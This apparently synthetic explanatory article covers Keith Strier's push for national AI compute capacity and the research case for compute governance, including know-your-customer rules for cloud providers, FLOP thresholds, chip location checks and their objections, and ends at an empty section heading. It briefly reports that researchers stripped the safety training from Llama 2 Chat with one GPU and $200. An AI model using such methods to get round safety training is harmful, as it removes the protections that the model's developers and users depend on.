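# Keith Strier's national AI compute agenda and the case for compute governance

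## Who Keith Strier is and what he argues about national AI compute

Keith Strier is a senior vice president at the American chip designer AMD and previously ran NVIDIA's business with foreign governments. Since 2021 he has argued that every country should measure the computing power it has for artificial intelligence, work out how much it needs, and expand it. Researchers in AI safety and policy care about the same computing power for another reason. Advanced AI depends on scarce, expensive hardware, so governments might use that hardware to oversee AI, restrict it or attach conditions to it, an idea called compute governance. People from both sides have worked on the same OECD project, but their recommendations to governments are only sometimes compatible.

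"Compute" means the specialised hardware and software that train and run AI systems, and also the amount of calculation they supply. The central component is the AI accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) that does AI arithmetic much faster than a general-purpose processor because it carries out many calculations at once. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion (10¹⁸) FLOP per second would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

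Training creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to fit data. Inference is running the finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, compared the two in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). A full training run takes more calculation than any single inference, but inference usually takes more over a system's lifetime, because developers train a model a few times and users run it constantly. Training also tends to need large central machines, while some inference can run on a phone, so a country can have plenty of capacity for one and too little for the other.

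### Career

Strier was the first global AI leader at the accounting and consulting firm EY. By April 2020 he was at NVIDIA, where he led AI Nations, a programme that, according to the NVIDIA AI Podcast's *NVIDIA's Keith Strier Talks AI Nations* (2020), helped government leaders develop plans for using AI. In January 2021 VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs* reported that he would lead a new OECD task force on national AI compute, which became the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate. He was also a founding member of the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the President, and according to his AMD biography he chaired its international working group in the first year. He later left NVIDIA for AMD, its rival in GPUs, to run "global AI markets".

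### The 2021 essay

Strier made his case most fully with Saurabh Mishra, an economist and former Stanford researcher, in *Computing to win*, an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The essay appears to date from early 2021, since they write that the VentureBeat interview took place "in January" and the Atlantic Council advertised a public discussion of the same questions for Wednesday 19 May.

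Mishra and Strier complained that governments planned for AI as though the hardware would already be there. Public cloud services had made ordinary computing available like a utility, and this made governments complacent about AI, which needs a more specialised stack. In the forty national AI plans they surveyed, an average of 269 words out of 23,202, or about 1.2 per cent, dealt with compute. They likened this to a national transport strategy with less than 2 per cent of its recommendations on roads, bridges and highways. They named France, Norway, India and Singapore as exceptions.

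The word count shows less than they took from it. They classed the other 98.8 per cent as "vision", although by their own description the plans also covered education, public-sector adoption and the reform of older industries. A short passage also does not mean a small budget, because governments often paid for supercomputers outside their AI strategies. The European Union and its partners, for example, had set up a joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, in 2018, with €7 billion for 2021–27. The survey does support the narrower but still useful claim that the people who wrote AI strategies seldom worked out what hardware those strategies required.

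Strier and Mishra then claimed that no government leader could say how much AI compute their country had, how that compared with other countries, or whether it was enough for the country's AI ambitions. In *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, a process note for the group he chaired, Strier (2021) explained why even the first question was hard to answer. Nobody had agreed on what makes compute "domestic", since a data centre inside the country may belong to a foreign company, and a government may depend on machines abroad. Adding up the performance of individual systems does not work well either, because the usual benchmarks apply under strict conditions that many systems never meet. Strier floated the cruder alternative of counting systems by performance class, as well as a composite index.

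The problem with the third question is that "enough" depends on the goal, and the goals in Strier's note include economic growth, competing in the global digital economy and attracting start-ups. These goals set no upper limit on hardware, so a government that starts from them will almost always find that it has a shortfall.

The three questions reflected a worry about unequal access to compute, which Strier and others call the compute divide. Training models such as GPT-3 already cost millions of dollars in compute, so a few large companies and elite universities dominated the research. Strier told VentureBeat that the same divide would emerge between nations.

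As a remedy, the essay recommended a hybrid approach in which governments complement public cloud services with investment in capacity that they own or control. This answers the obvious objection to the comparison with roads, which is that compute can be used from abroad, as when a researcher in Nairobi rents a GPU in Frankfurt. Strier and Mishra also told planners to expect computing to move out of the data centre. Parked self-driving trucks might pool their on-board computers overnight as a "virtual" supercomputer, and Strier's OECD note repeated a forecast that 80 per cent of AI compute would move to the "edge", meaning phones, vehicles and other devices, within a few years. By 2026 Strier was predicting nation-scale infrastructure with matching energy systems.

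In their most unusual proposal, which takes up half a sentence, Strier and Mishra said each country should have a continuity plan for AI compute, "and possibly a strategic reserve", so that critical public research and government functions could carry on through a disruption. They did not say how large the reserve should be or who would hold it. Chips, unlike oil, go out of date. When the OECD looked at the world's 500 top-ranked supercomputers in late 2022, nearly nine in ten came from the previous five years. A reserve would probably have to consist of working machines that the state had the right to commandeer, which is a more contentious policy than stockpiling.

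### The OECD blueprint

Strier and Mishra asked governments to write national AI compute plans with sections on capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Two years later the OECD built its blueprint on the same three headings. Strier co-chaired the expert group with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Tamsin Heath of the British government, but he did not write the blueprint. Celine Caira of the OECD staff led the drafting, with a contribution from the governance researcher Lennart Heim, and a committee of member governments approved the text.

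In the OECD's version, a government assesses capacity in stages, measuring present supply and demand, estimating how both will change, and then continuing to monitor them. The OECD also reordered the three questions, putting what a country needs before how it ranks. Effectiveness is about whether people can use the machines. A shortage of engineers, high prices or restrictive usage rights can leave excellent hardware idle. Strier and Mishra had already raised this possibility and proposed mainly education and training schemes in response. The OECD's resilience questions cover the location and ownership of compute, supply chains, cyberattacks, electricity grid capacity, and energy and water use, but not the strategic reserve.

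The blueprint's most practical idea is the choice between "scaling up" and "scaling out". Scaling up means buying a few large systems, which can train the biggest models and might produce breakthroughs in a field such as medicine. Scaling out means buying many small systems for students, start-ups and ordinary research, where wide access matters more than record performance. The OECD gave Thailand and Indonesia as examples of scaling out, with government-supported clusters spread across universities, and remarked that even a good data-science laptop can help to close a compute divide. For an emerging economy with few data centres and few science graduates, it first suggested learning how to make the best use of the global supply of compute, which is much more modest advice than telling every country to build. The distinction also matters for compute governance, because scaling up produces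 the machines that can train the most powerful models.

Under the blueprint, compute could count as "sovereign" if it "is subject to domestic laws and regulations", regardless of who owns it. An American cloud company's data centre in Jakarta might qualify. The OECD did not settle what happens when two countries' laws apply to the same machine.

NVIDIA's definition of the word is stricter. Angie Lee's post on the company's blog, *What Is Sovereign AI?*, defined sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". (NVIDIA's Brazilian blog lists the post under Strier, but the English original credits Lee.) The company's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities* describes national "AI factories", its term for data centres that produce AI, as locally owned, operated and governed. The Jakarta data centre does not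 qualify because it is not locally owned. But a locally owned centre full of imported NVIDIA chips does qualify, and several of Lee's examples, including Scaleway in France and Tata in India, are of that kind. On this definition, a country becomes sovereign by buying hardware, even if all of it comes from one foreign company.

The blueprint does not answer its starting questions very well. It offers a framework and a list of candidate indicators, but no estimate of any country's AI compute. The expert group's survey drew 118 complete responses from people who already knew the subject. Of these, 27 per cent said they measured their AI compute capacity and 31 per cent said they did not; 52 per cent had trouble getting enough of it, and cost was the barrier they named most often. These answers describe organisations, so they cannot replace national figures. A handful of hardware and cloud companies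 hold most of the better data and treat it as commercially sensitive. One large cloud provider gave the OECD a rough split of its customers' spending between training and inference, on condition of anonymity.

### The 2026 speech and the figure of 34 countries

Strier updated his argument in a 2026 speech to American government contractors, which ExecutiveBiz reported in *AI Sovereignty Is Key to National Security, Says AMD Global AI Leader*. He had emphasized economic growth in 2021, but now he put national security, sovereignty and the speed of science first. He said AI could compress a 20-year cycle of discovery into two years.

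The new element was "silicon diversity", his term for relying on several chip suppliers and designs instead of one. "You do not want to lock in your future to one platform," he told the audience. In 2021 he had advised mixing clouds for resilience. One would expect an AMD executive to recommend mixing chips, but the advice also addresses a real gap in NVIDIA's idea of sovereignty, since a country that owns its data centres but can run only one company's chips depends on that company for prices, deliveries and software.

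Strier also predicted "10,000 times more compute capacity than we have today", but ExecutiveBiz gave no date or baseline for the prediction. Growth of that size requires a little over thirteen doublings, which would take about eleven years if capacity doubled every ten months and nearly twenty-seven if it doubled every two years. Without a date and a baseline, a government could not use the prediction to plan a power station.

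Strier also said in the speech, according to ExecutiveBiz's paraphrase, that all of the world's supercomputing capability sits in just 34 countries. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a short text from his NVIDIA years, he had put the number at 31 of the 193 members of the United Nations, counting countries with a machine in the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. The OECD counted 34 economies in the November 2022 edition, the same number as in the speech. He may have had a newer list in mind. If not, his figure was more than three years old, six later editions had come out, and it can't be used to show how many countries had such a machine in 2026.

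The count of countries in the Top500 has bigger problems than its age. Owners enter the list voluntarily, and the ranking tests how fast a machine solves linear equations, with no separate measure of AI work. Counting countries also hides how lopsided the distribution is. In November 2022 China had 162 of the 500 machines and the United States 127, yet the American machines supplied 44 per cent of the total performance and the Chinese ones 11 per cent. Six economies had a single machine each. Strier's earlier text goes further, concluding from the 31 countries that 80 per cent of governments lacked the domestic capacity to train a large-scale model and must import foreign ones and pay royalties. That conclusion does not follow, because a private cluster that was never entered in the ranking can train a model, and a machine near the bottom of the list may be too small to. Openly released models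 have also weakened the claim about royalties. The Top500 is weak evidence that most countries have very little of this hardware, though that is probably true.

### His commercial interest

For as long as Strier has advised governments to measure and expand their compute, he has worked for companies that sell it. *Keith Strier*, an OECD speaker biography, lists him as responsible for NVIDIA's "commercial business" with foreign governments, co-chair of the OECD expert group and chair of NAIAC's international work, all at the same time. When AMD hired him, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said his record as an adviser to countries and companies would "help accelerate adoption of AMD-powered solutions", CIO Influence reported.

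When the OECD announced the task force, the editors of The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Computation as a National Resource* that governments like to improve their standard metrics, and that companies that sell processing power have a reason to encourage them to do so by investing in infrastructure. The editors supported such investment if it gave AI researchers more resources.

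In Strier's defence, the gap in measurement was real, and people with no commercial interest saw it too. Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, told VentureBeat that member countries had nothing to help them assess what compute they had and needed, and that some were making large investments without good information. The OECD took up Strier's question and concluded in 2023 that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. This endorsement was not fully independent, because of Strier's position in the group, which also included people from Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. But officials from Germany, Singapore and the United States also contributed, and the blueprint is more cautious about building compute than Strier is.

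Governments do not know how much compute they have, which supports Strier's recommendation to count it but not necessarily his recommendation to build more. A government that counted might find a shortage, or it might find machines sitting idle because it lacks the staff to run them. By 2026 Strier was no longer waiting for the count, and he told the contractors, "You have to build supercomputers."

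### His record on AI safety and export controls

Strier has written little about the dangers of AI itself. He came closest in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, where he argued that a nation's gains from AI depend on its capacity to produce and consume it, and on rules that define and enforce "responsible use". He did not name any such rule. He writes more often about environmental harm. In the 2021 essay, he asked governments to pay attention to the carbon emissions from large-scale computing, and in 2022 he co-wrote a post for the OECD on AI's good and bad effects on the planet.

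Strier takes no position on catastrophic risk, legal duties for developers who train very large models, or export controls in any of these writings or in the reported parts of the 2026 speech. A 2025 podcast interview, Beyond CUDA's *Why the World Needs AMD for Sovereign AI*, has chapters on a "GPU land-grab by governments" and on data centres as the real bottleneck. No chapter title mentions safety or export rules, though he may have discussed them in passing. Export controls are the stranger omission because they require a government licence to send certain chips to certain buyers or countries, and so help determine which of the governments he advises can get the hardware.

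NAIAC took up AI safety while Strier was a member. The archive in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists a recommendation on institutional structures for safer AI systems and a statement on AI and existential risk, both from October 2023, a recommendation on the US AI Safety Institute from December 2023, and a set of findings on AI safety from May 2024. These are the committee's positions, and Strier's membership is not evidence of what he thinks about existential risk. In its *Year 1 Report* (2023), NAIAC cautioned that the text "does not necessarily represent the complete opinion of each individual Committee member". In the report's international section, the area closest to Strier's own post, NAIAC asks the government to promote a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk abroad and to form a coalition on AI for climate work.

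## The case for governing AI through compute

Strier and Mishra treated compute as something most countries lack. Researchers in AI governance start from the same scarcity and ask what it could allow a government to learn or prevent. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) first set out the idea in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though they credit Tim Hwang with raising it in 2018. Five of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, so this side of the debate has industry ties too. Heim had also contributed to the OECD blueprint. The group disagreed about which of its policy ideas, if any, were desirable, and presented many as sketches.

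### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

From about 2010, developers doubled the compute in their largest training runs roughly every six months, and the models got steadily better at their training task. The most capable general-purpose models therefore tended to be the ones trained with the most compute. If that holds, a government that knows who has the largest concentrations of compute also knows, roughly, who could build the next model with dangerous new abilities.

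AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and governments can control compute much more easily than the other three. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. By contrast, two customers cannot use the same chip at once, and whoever holds the chip can cut off either of them. Chips also have a known speed, so a regulator can count them and calculate how much computing power they supply.

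Large clusters are hard to hide. Amazon's cloud business announced a machine with 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs permits and a grid connection. Very few companies supply advanced AI chips, so a rule that binds a handful of firms can reach almost the whole supply. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

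Detection is the weakest part of this case. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they cannot show what is running inside, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a government needs the owner to tell it what a data centre is running.

Governments regulate harmful uses of most products, and Sastry and colleagues expected them to do the same for AI, but thought such rules too weak for the worst cases. One copy of a finished model runs on little hardware, so regulators cannot find every copy, and a criminal group that has stolen a model will not comply with licensing rules. A model might also do damage inside the company that developed it before its release. Training needs far more hardware in one place, which gives regulators a better chance of detecting it.

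### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute in AI governance into three "capacities". One is visibility, which means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. Governments can start with public information about large data centres, then require developers and cloud companies to report large amounts of compute. A more ambitious option is an international register in which chip makers and sellers record every transfer of an advanced chip. But knowing how much compute there is without knowing its purpose can do harm. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when wrong estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure for an American build-up.

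Allocation means influencing who gets compute. It includes denying chips to a rival, but Sastry and colleagues' standard examples are governments that invest in domestic supercomputers and share out time on them. On this definition, building national compute can itself be compute governance. A government steers AI when it builds a cluster and gives priority to vaccine research or cyber defence, but steers it very little if it rents the cluster to the highest bidder. Sastry and colleagues also favoured wider access for poorer countries. Since new data centres there would take years, they suggested reserving some existing capacity at subsidised prices in the meantime. They wanted oversight of subsidised users too, because publicly funded projects can still be risky.

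They also discuss a compute reserve. A government or group of governments would buy most of the world's newest AI chips and release them at a rate that slowed or sped up AI progress, much as a central bank manages the money supply. Strier and Mishra's strategic reserve, by contrast, is meant for emergencies. They acknowledge that the purchase would be enormously expensive, that the chips would lose value in storage, and that a few officials would control how fast AI advances.

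Enforcement means stopping or punishing people who break the rules. In the most practical example, cloud companies could refuse to provide large amounts of compute to a developer who had not passed a safety audit.

### A know-your-customer scheme for cloud providers

In 2023 American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud provider, and the provider had no duty to check who it was. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed to close this loophole with a rule from banking. Banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones, and the proposal would require cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon to do the same for their largest AI customers. The paper left open whether to include companies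 that train models on their own machines. This is a serious gap, because those developers have no outside provider to report them.

The scheme would cover any customer who used more than a set total of FLOP, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total without looking at anyone's data. On Sastry and colleagues' figures, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour in a training run and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so a customer would reach the threshold after some 19 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for eleven weeks. Egan and Heim wanted warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which would come in the sixth and ninth weeks. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The provider would usually know much earlier, because customers arrange rentals of 10,000 connected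 chips through its sales department.

The conversion is rough, partly because the provider cannot see what share of a chip's top speed a training run gets. Sastry and colleagues assumed 30 per cent, but at full speed the same customer would reach the same amount of compute in a little over three weeks. Experiments and failed attempts also count, and can bring a project's total to two to four times the compute in its final training run.

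The provider would verify the company's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and keep the records itself. It would report customers to the government only if they matched a high-risk profile, for example because they were on a sanctions list, had strong links to a country of concern, or wanted far more compute than the current leading models had needed. The government would learn who these customers were and roughly what they said they were doing, but not what the resulting model could do.

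The government could then order the provider to suspend a customer who broke the rules. It could also fine providers that failed to check, and require a licence before listed foreign companies could pass the threshold. If safety practices became mandatory, providers could ask customers to prove they follow them before granting access. Egan and Heim preferred this approach to a ban on Chinese cloud customers because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported one.

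Bank reporting also shows how the compute scheme could fail. Bank customers learned to split deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and an AI developer could likewise split a project among several providers or shell companies. Providers would have to compare customers to catch this, which antitrust law might prevent. American regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. To keep the compute scheme up to date, Egan and Heim suggested that NAIAC, the committee on which Strier sat, set up a working group on compute controls.

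The US government took up the idea and changed it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would apply only to foreign customers of cloud companies. According to the National Law Review's summary, companies would have to identify these customers and report when foreigners trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and the department could restrict some foreign customers' access. The trigger for a report was also vaguer than a running total of FLOP. A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of such training, which included deliberately ignoring a high probability of it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's note *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024).

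AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023, which was the source of the training reports. The other order, issued in the last days of Trump's first term, concerned identity checks on foreign cloud customers, so those checks kept their legal basis.

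### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, and nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any known model had used. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller specialised model might help someone design a weapon. Developers of models above the threshold had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million, but their calculation is for a training run the size of GPT-4's. At the same prices, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $520 million.

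The federal threshold ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union and California have their own. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

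The revenue test partly answers a criticism from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who favours private, competing regulators. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argued that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon catch small firms that cannot afford to comply. He also said that many thresholds would have missed the early "reasoning" models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. Developers make these models by training an existing model further on problems and rewarding success. Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models.

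Without the order, the US government relied more on developers to share information voluntarily. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers judged that this would probably not be enough, and advised the government to prepare a fallback plan for mandatory reporting and testing. They put the American share of the world's compute at 74 per cent, almost all of it privately owned, so an American reporting rule would cover much of the world's compute even if no other country adopted one.

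### Checks built into chips

Sastry and colleagues also asked whether the hardware could enforce rules by itself. A chip might be designed to exchange data at high speed with no more than an approved number of others, which would prevent anyone from assembling a large cluster. It might need a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop without one. A large training run might start only after several parties had authorised it, as with the locks on nuclear weapons. They called this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" and said its feasibility was unproven.

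The Chip Security Act, the proposal before the US Congress in late 2026, is much more modest. It covers only the location of exported chips, because its purpose is to catch smuggling to China, and the government would not learn from it what the chips are computing. The permitted methods range from inspections and company attestations to chips that signal their own location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). One way to check such a signal is to time it. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China.

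In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could do it. The only evidence for this is Foster's word, since NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Simple location checks therefore look feasible, though this tool is for willing customers and does not have to withstand smugglers' efforts to evade it.

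In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that might be added to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, found weaknesses in the version that a House committee had passed in March. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and could choose "periodic" inspections. Rehman objected that, unlike nuclear inspections, these need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived.

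### Objections

A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. More models cross it as budgets grow, and better methods let developers reach a given ability while staying below it. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about thirteenfold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months. This example measures the cost of running models, so it does not show how fast a training threshold goes out of date, but cheap use also spreads an ability to people whom no regulator is watching.

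Sastry and colleagues expected costs to fall, but argued that the newest abilities would still appear first among the few developers with the most compute. Governments could use the time before others caught up to prepare, for example by giving compute to people working on defences against cyberattacks and new pathogens. How much this helps depends on how long that time lasts. If costs fall thirteenfold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost less than 50 cents in three years. Some dangers also require little compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200, and Sastry and colleagues accepted that compute governance cannot address such cases.

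Compute rules also have trouble with inference, the running of trained models. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, inference already used most AI compute, and they expected its share to grow. A training threshold doesn't count inference, and a know-your-customer scheme might count too much of it, because a provider that sees only chip-hours cannot always tell it from training. A chatbot company running 2,000 chips around the clock would pass the GPT-4 mark in about thirteen months without training anything, unless the count restarted. Egan and Heim left inference for later work. Some technical clues could help distinguish the two, since a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads local data. Regulators could still identify the largest operators, who need thousands of chips, but they would miss small deployments.

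The supporters' best reply to privacy concerns is that they want to monitor very little. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and small users, and they estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips. Egan and Heim's scheme mostly uses billing data that the provider already has. This reply works for reports from cloud companies but is less convincing for chips that inspect their own workloads. Ball called such chips a government-mandated security vulnerability at the very least. He pointed to the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through the access that the law requires for police wiretaps.

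Control over compute also gives power over anyone who needs it. Sastry and colleagues warned that a government could use this power to suppress dissent or protect favoured companies, and that anyone with a veto over training runs could block useful research. They recommended judicial review, public reports, whistleblower protection and a review of every threshold at least once a year. These safeguards are sensible, but they would do little in a country without independent courts.

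Ball doubted that AI governance could rely so heavily on chips. He granted that compute is far easier for a government to see than software, and that American chip controls had worked "reasonably well" so far. But the controls had also pushed China to develop its own chips, and he expected every further restriction, including checks built into American hardware, to strengthen that incentive. Once rival chips were good enough, the United States would lose its leverage. Sastry and colleagues list the same danger, but disagree with Ball mainly about how much a government can achieve before it happens. Ball called a rival supply "inevitable" but did not say when he expected it.

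Ball also thought it senseless to deny compute to one's own economy. This objection applies to quotas and remote licences, but much less to reporting, which doesn't restrict access to compute. He did see a use for rules for data centres, and endorsed a proposal to speed up federal permits for large clusters whose owners accept strict cybersecurity requirements.

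## Where the two positions overlap: measurement, access and concentration

Strier and the compute-governance researchers both want governments to start by measuring compute. At the OECD, Strier worked with Heim and with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier directed policy at OpenAI. Their collaboration shows that people with quite different aims wanted the same figures, but not that they agreed on what governments should do with them.

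### Counting for investment and counting for oversight

When the OECD announced the group, Clark compared compute to electricity and oil, and told VentureBeat that governments would struggle to build policy around such resources if nobody measured them. Strier wanted the measurements to guide investment.

Clark's reason covers many kinds of policy, and later in 2021 he was more specific. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, wanted governments to use data on AI as routinely as they use data on inflation. Strier could have given some of the same reasons, such as comparing the strength of countries' AI industries and deciding which research to fund. But Whittlestone and Clark also wanted to know what share of the talent, data and compute each organisation controlled, so that policymakers could decide whom to regulate and where to intervene.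 Strier has not given this reason in his essays, his OECD note or the reported parts of his 2026 speech.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments neglected measurement, companies would pay for schemes that served narrow commercial interests. The OECD group ran some risk of this because an NVIDIA vice president co-chaired it.

An investment planner needs a national total of compute, which can be rough and a year old because data centres take years to build. A regulator worried about dangerous models needs to know who is running each large job, preferably before it finishes. Cloud companies' billing records, the basis of Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme, could supply much of this information, but the OECD had no legal power to demand them. A statistics office could publish the national total, but a government would probably have to use legal powers to collect a list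 of who is training what, and keep it secret, because the list would be valuable to competitors and spies.

Some data would serve both purposes. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles, along with AI capabilities and incidents. Officials could add up the reported stockpiles, excluding chips held abroad, to get a good part of the domestic total that Strier wants, broken down by company.

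### The OECD's map of cloud compute

In 2021 the task force planned to start with government-owned machines and leave out public cloud services such as Amazon's. The method the OECD published in 2025 instead counts only the public cloud, meaning computing that anyone can rent on demand. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that cloud companies list what they offer, while government facilities and private clusters often publish little.

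The OECD developed the method with researchers from Oxford. They check the websites and customer interfaces of nine providers, which together receive over 70 per cent of global public cloud spending. Each provider groups its data centres into "regions", and the researchers record which AI chips a customer can rent in each. They can then sort countries by whether the available chips are good enough to train advanced models or only to run them.

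A 2023 pilot with six providers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training and four more had chips suitable only for running models, which leaves 21 of the 38 members with no AI chips in the public cloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported a later count of 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries could support training. The figure of 33 is close to Strier's 34 only by coincidence, since he was counting countries with supercomputers.

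The biggest gap in the OECD's method is that it doesn't count chips. In the current version, software queries each provider about its "availability zones" (smaller units within a region), and the OECD assigns each zone to a tier based on the best chip offered there. A zone with a dozen H100s therefore counts the same as one with 50,000.

According to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*, the OECD found that nearly half of all AI-ready cloud regions are in the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) updated in August 2026, puts the two countries' share of the computing power for frontier AI at 90 per cent, using data from June 2025. The OECD figure is lower partly because it excludes private clusters, and probably also because American and Chinese cloud regions are larger than those elsewhere. The OECD's map therefore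 makes compute look much more evenly spread than it is.

The current version also leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and Huawei, which the OECD intends to add. Until it does, the map will not include projects such as Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which CNAS lists with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs on Oracle's cloud.

The OECD now lists compute governance as one reason to map compute, because a government with jurisdiction over the machines can enforce standards and manage access to them. The map can show whether a country has such machines on its territory, but not how they are used.

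### What one cluster can train

A single cluster shows how far an inventory can go. One of Lee's examples of sovereign AI is a machine that the French cloud company Scaleway was building from 1,016 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If a training run gets 40 per cent of that speed and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster performs:

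1,016 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Scaleway's cluster would need about 285 days to reach the threshold, and a cluster ten times larger would need about four weeks.

French officials with a perfect inventory of every chip in both clusters still would not know whether anyone had trained a model above the threshold. The larger cluster's owner might use it to run a chatbot all year, or divide it among 200 customers with small projects. The smaller cluster might be contributing to a training run spread over several sites. A French developer might also train its model in Iowa, outside the French inventory, but the Act would still apply once it put the model on the European market.

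The inventory does at least put an upper limit on how much computation a site can do in a given time. A site with 100 H100s would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at the same rate, so officials could safely ignore it. Regulators can therefore use chip counts to decide which sites to ask about.

South Korea provides a real case of about the same size. The telecoms company SK Telecom led the development of A.X K1, a language model in a government-funded programme, and trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 NVIDIA H200 chips, according to CNAS. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A.X K1 uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters at a time, and it had about 10 trillion tokens of data:

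6 × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a fifth of the European threshold. An outsider can calculate this only because the developers published the sizes of the model and its training data. SK Telecom bought the chips itself, so the OECD's map would not show them, and a know-your-customer scheme limited to cloud companies would not have covered the training run.

### Conditions on public compute

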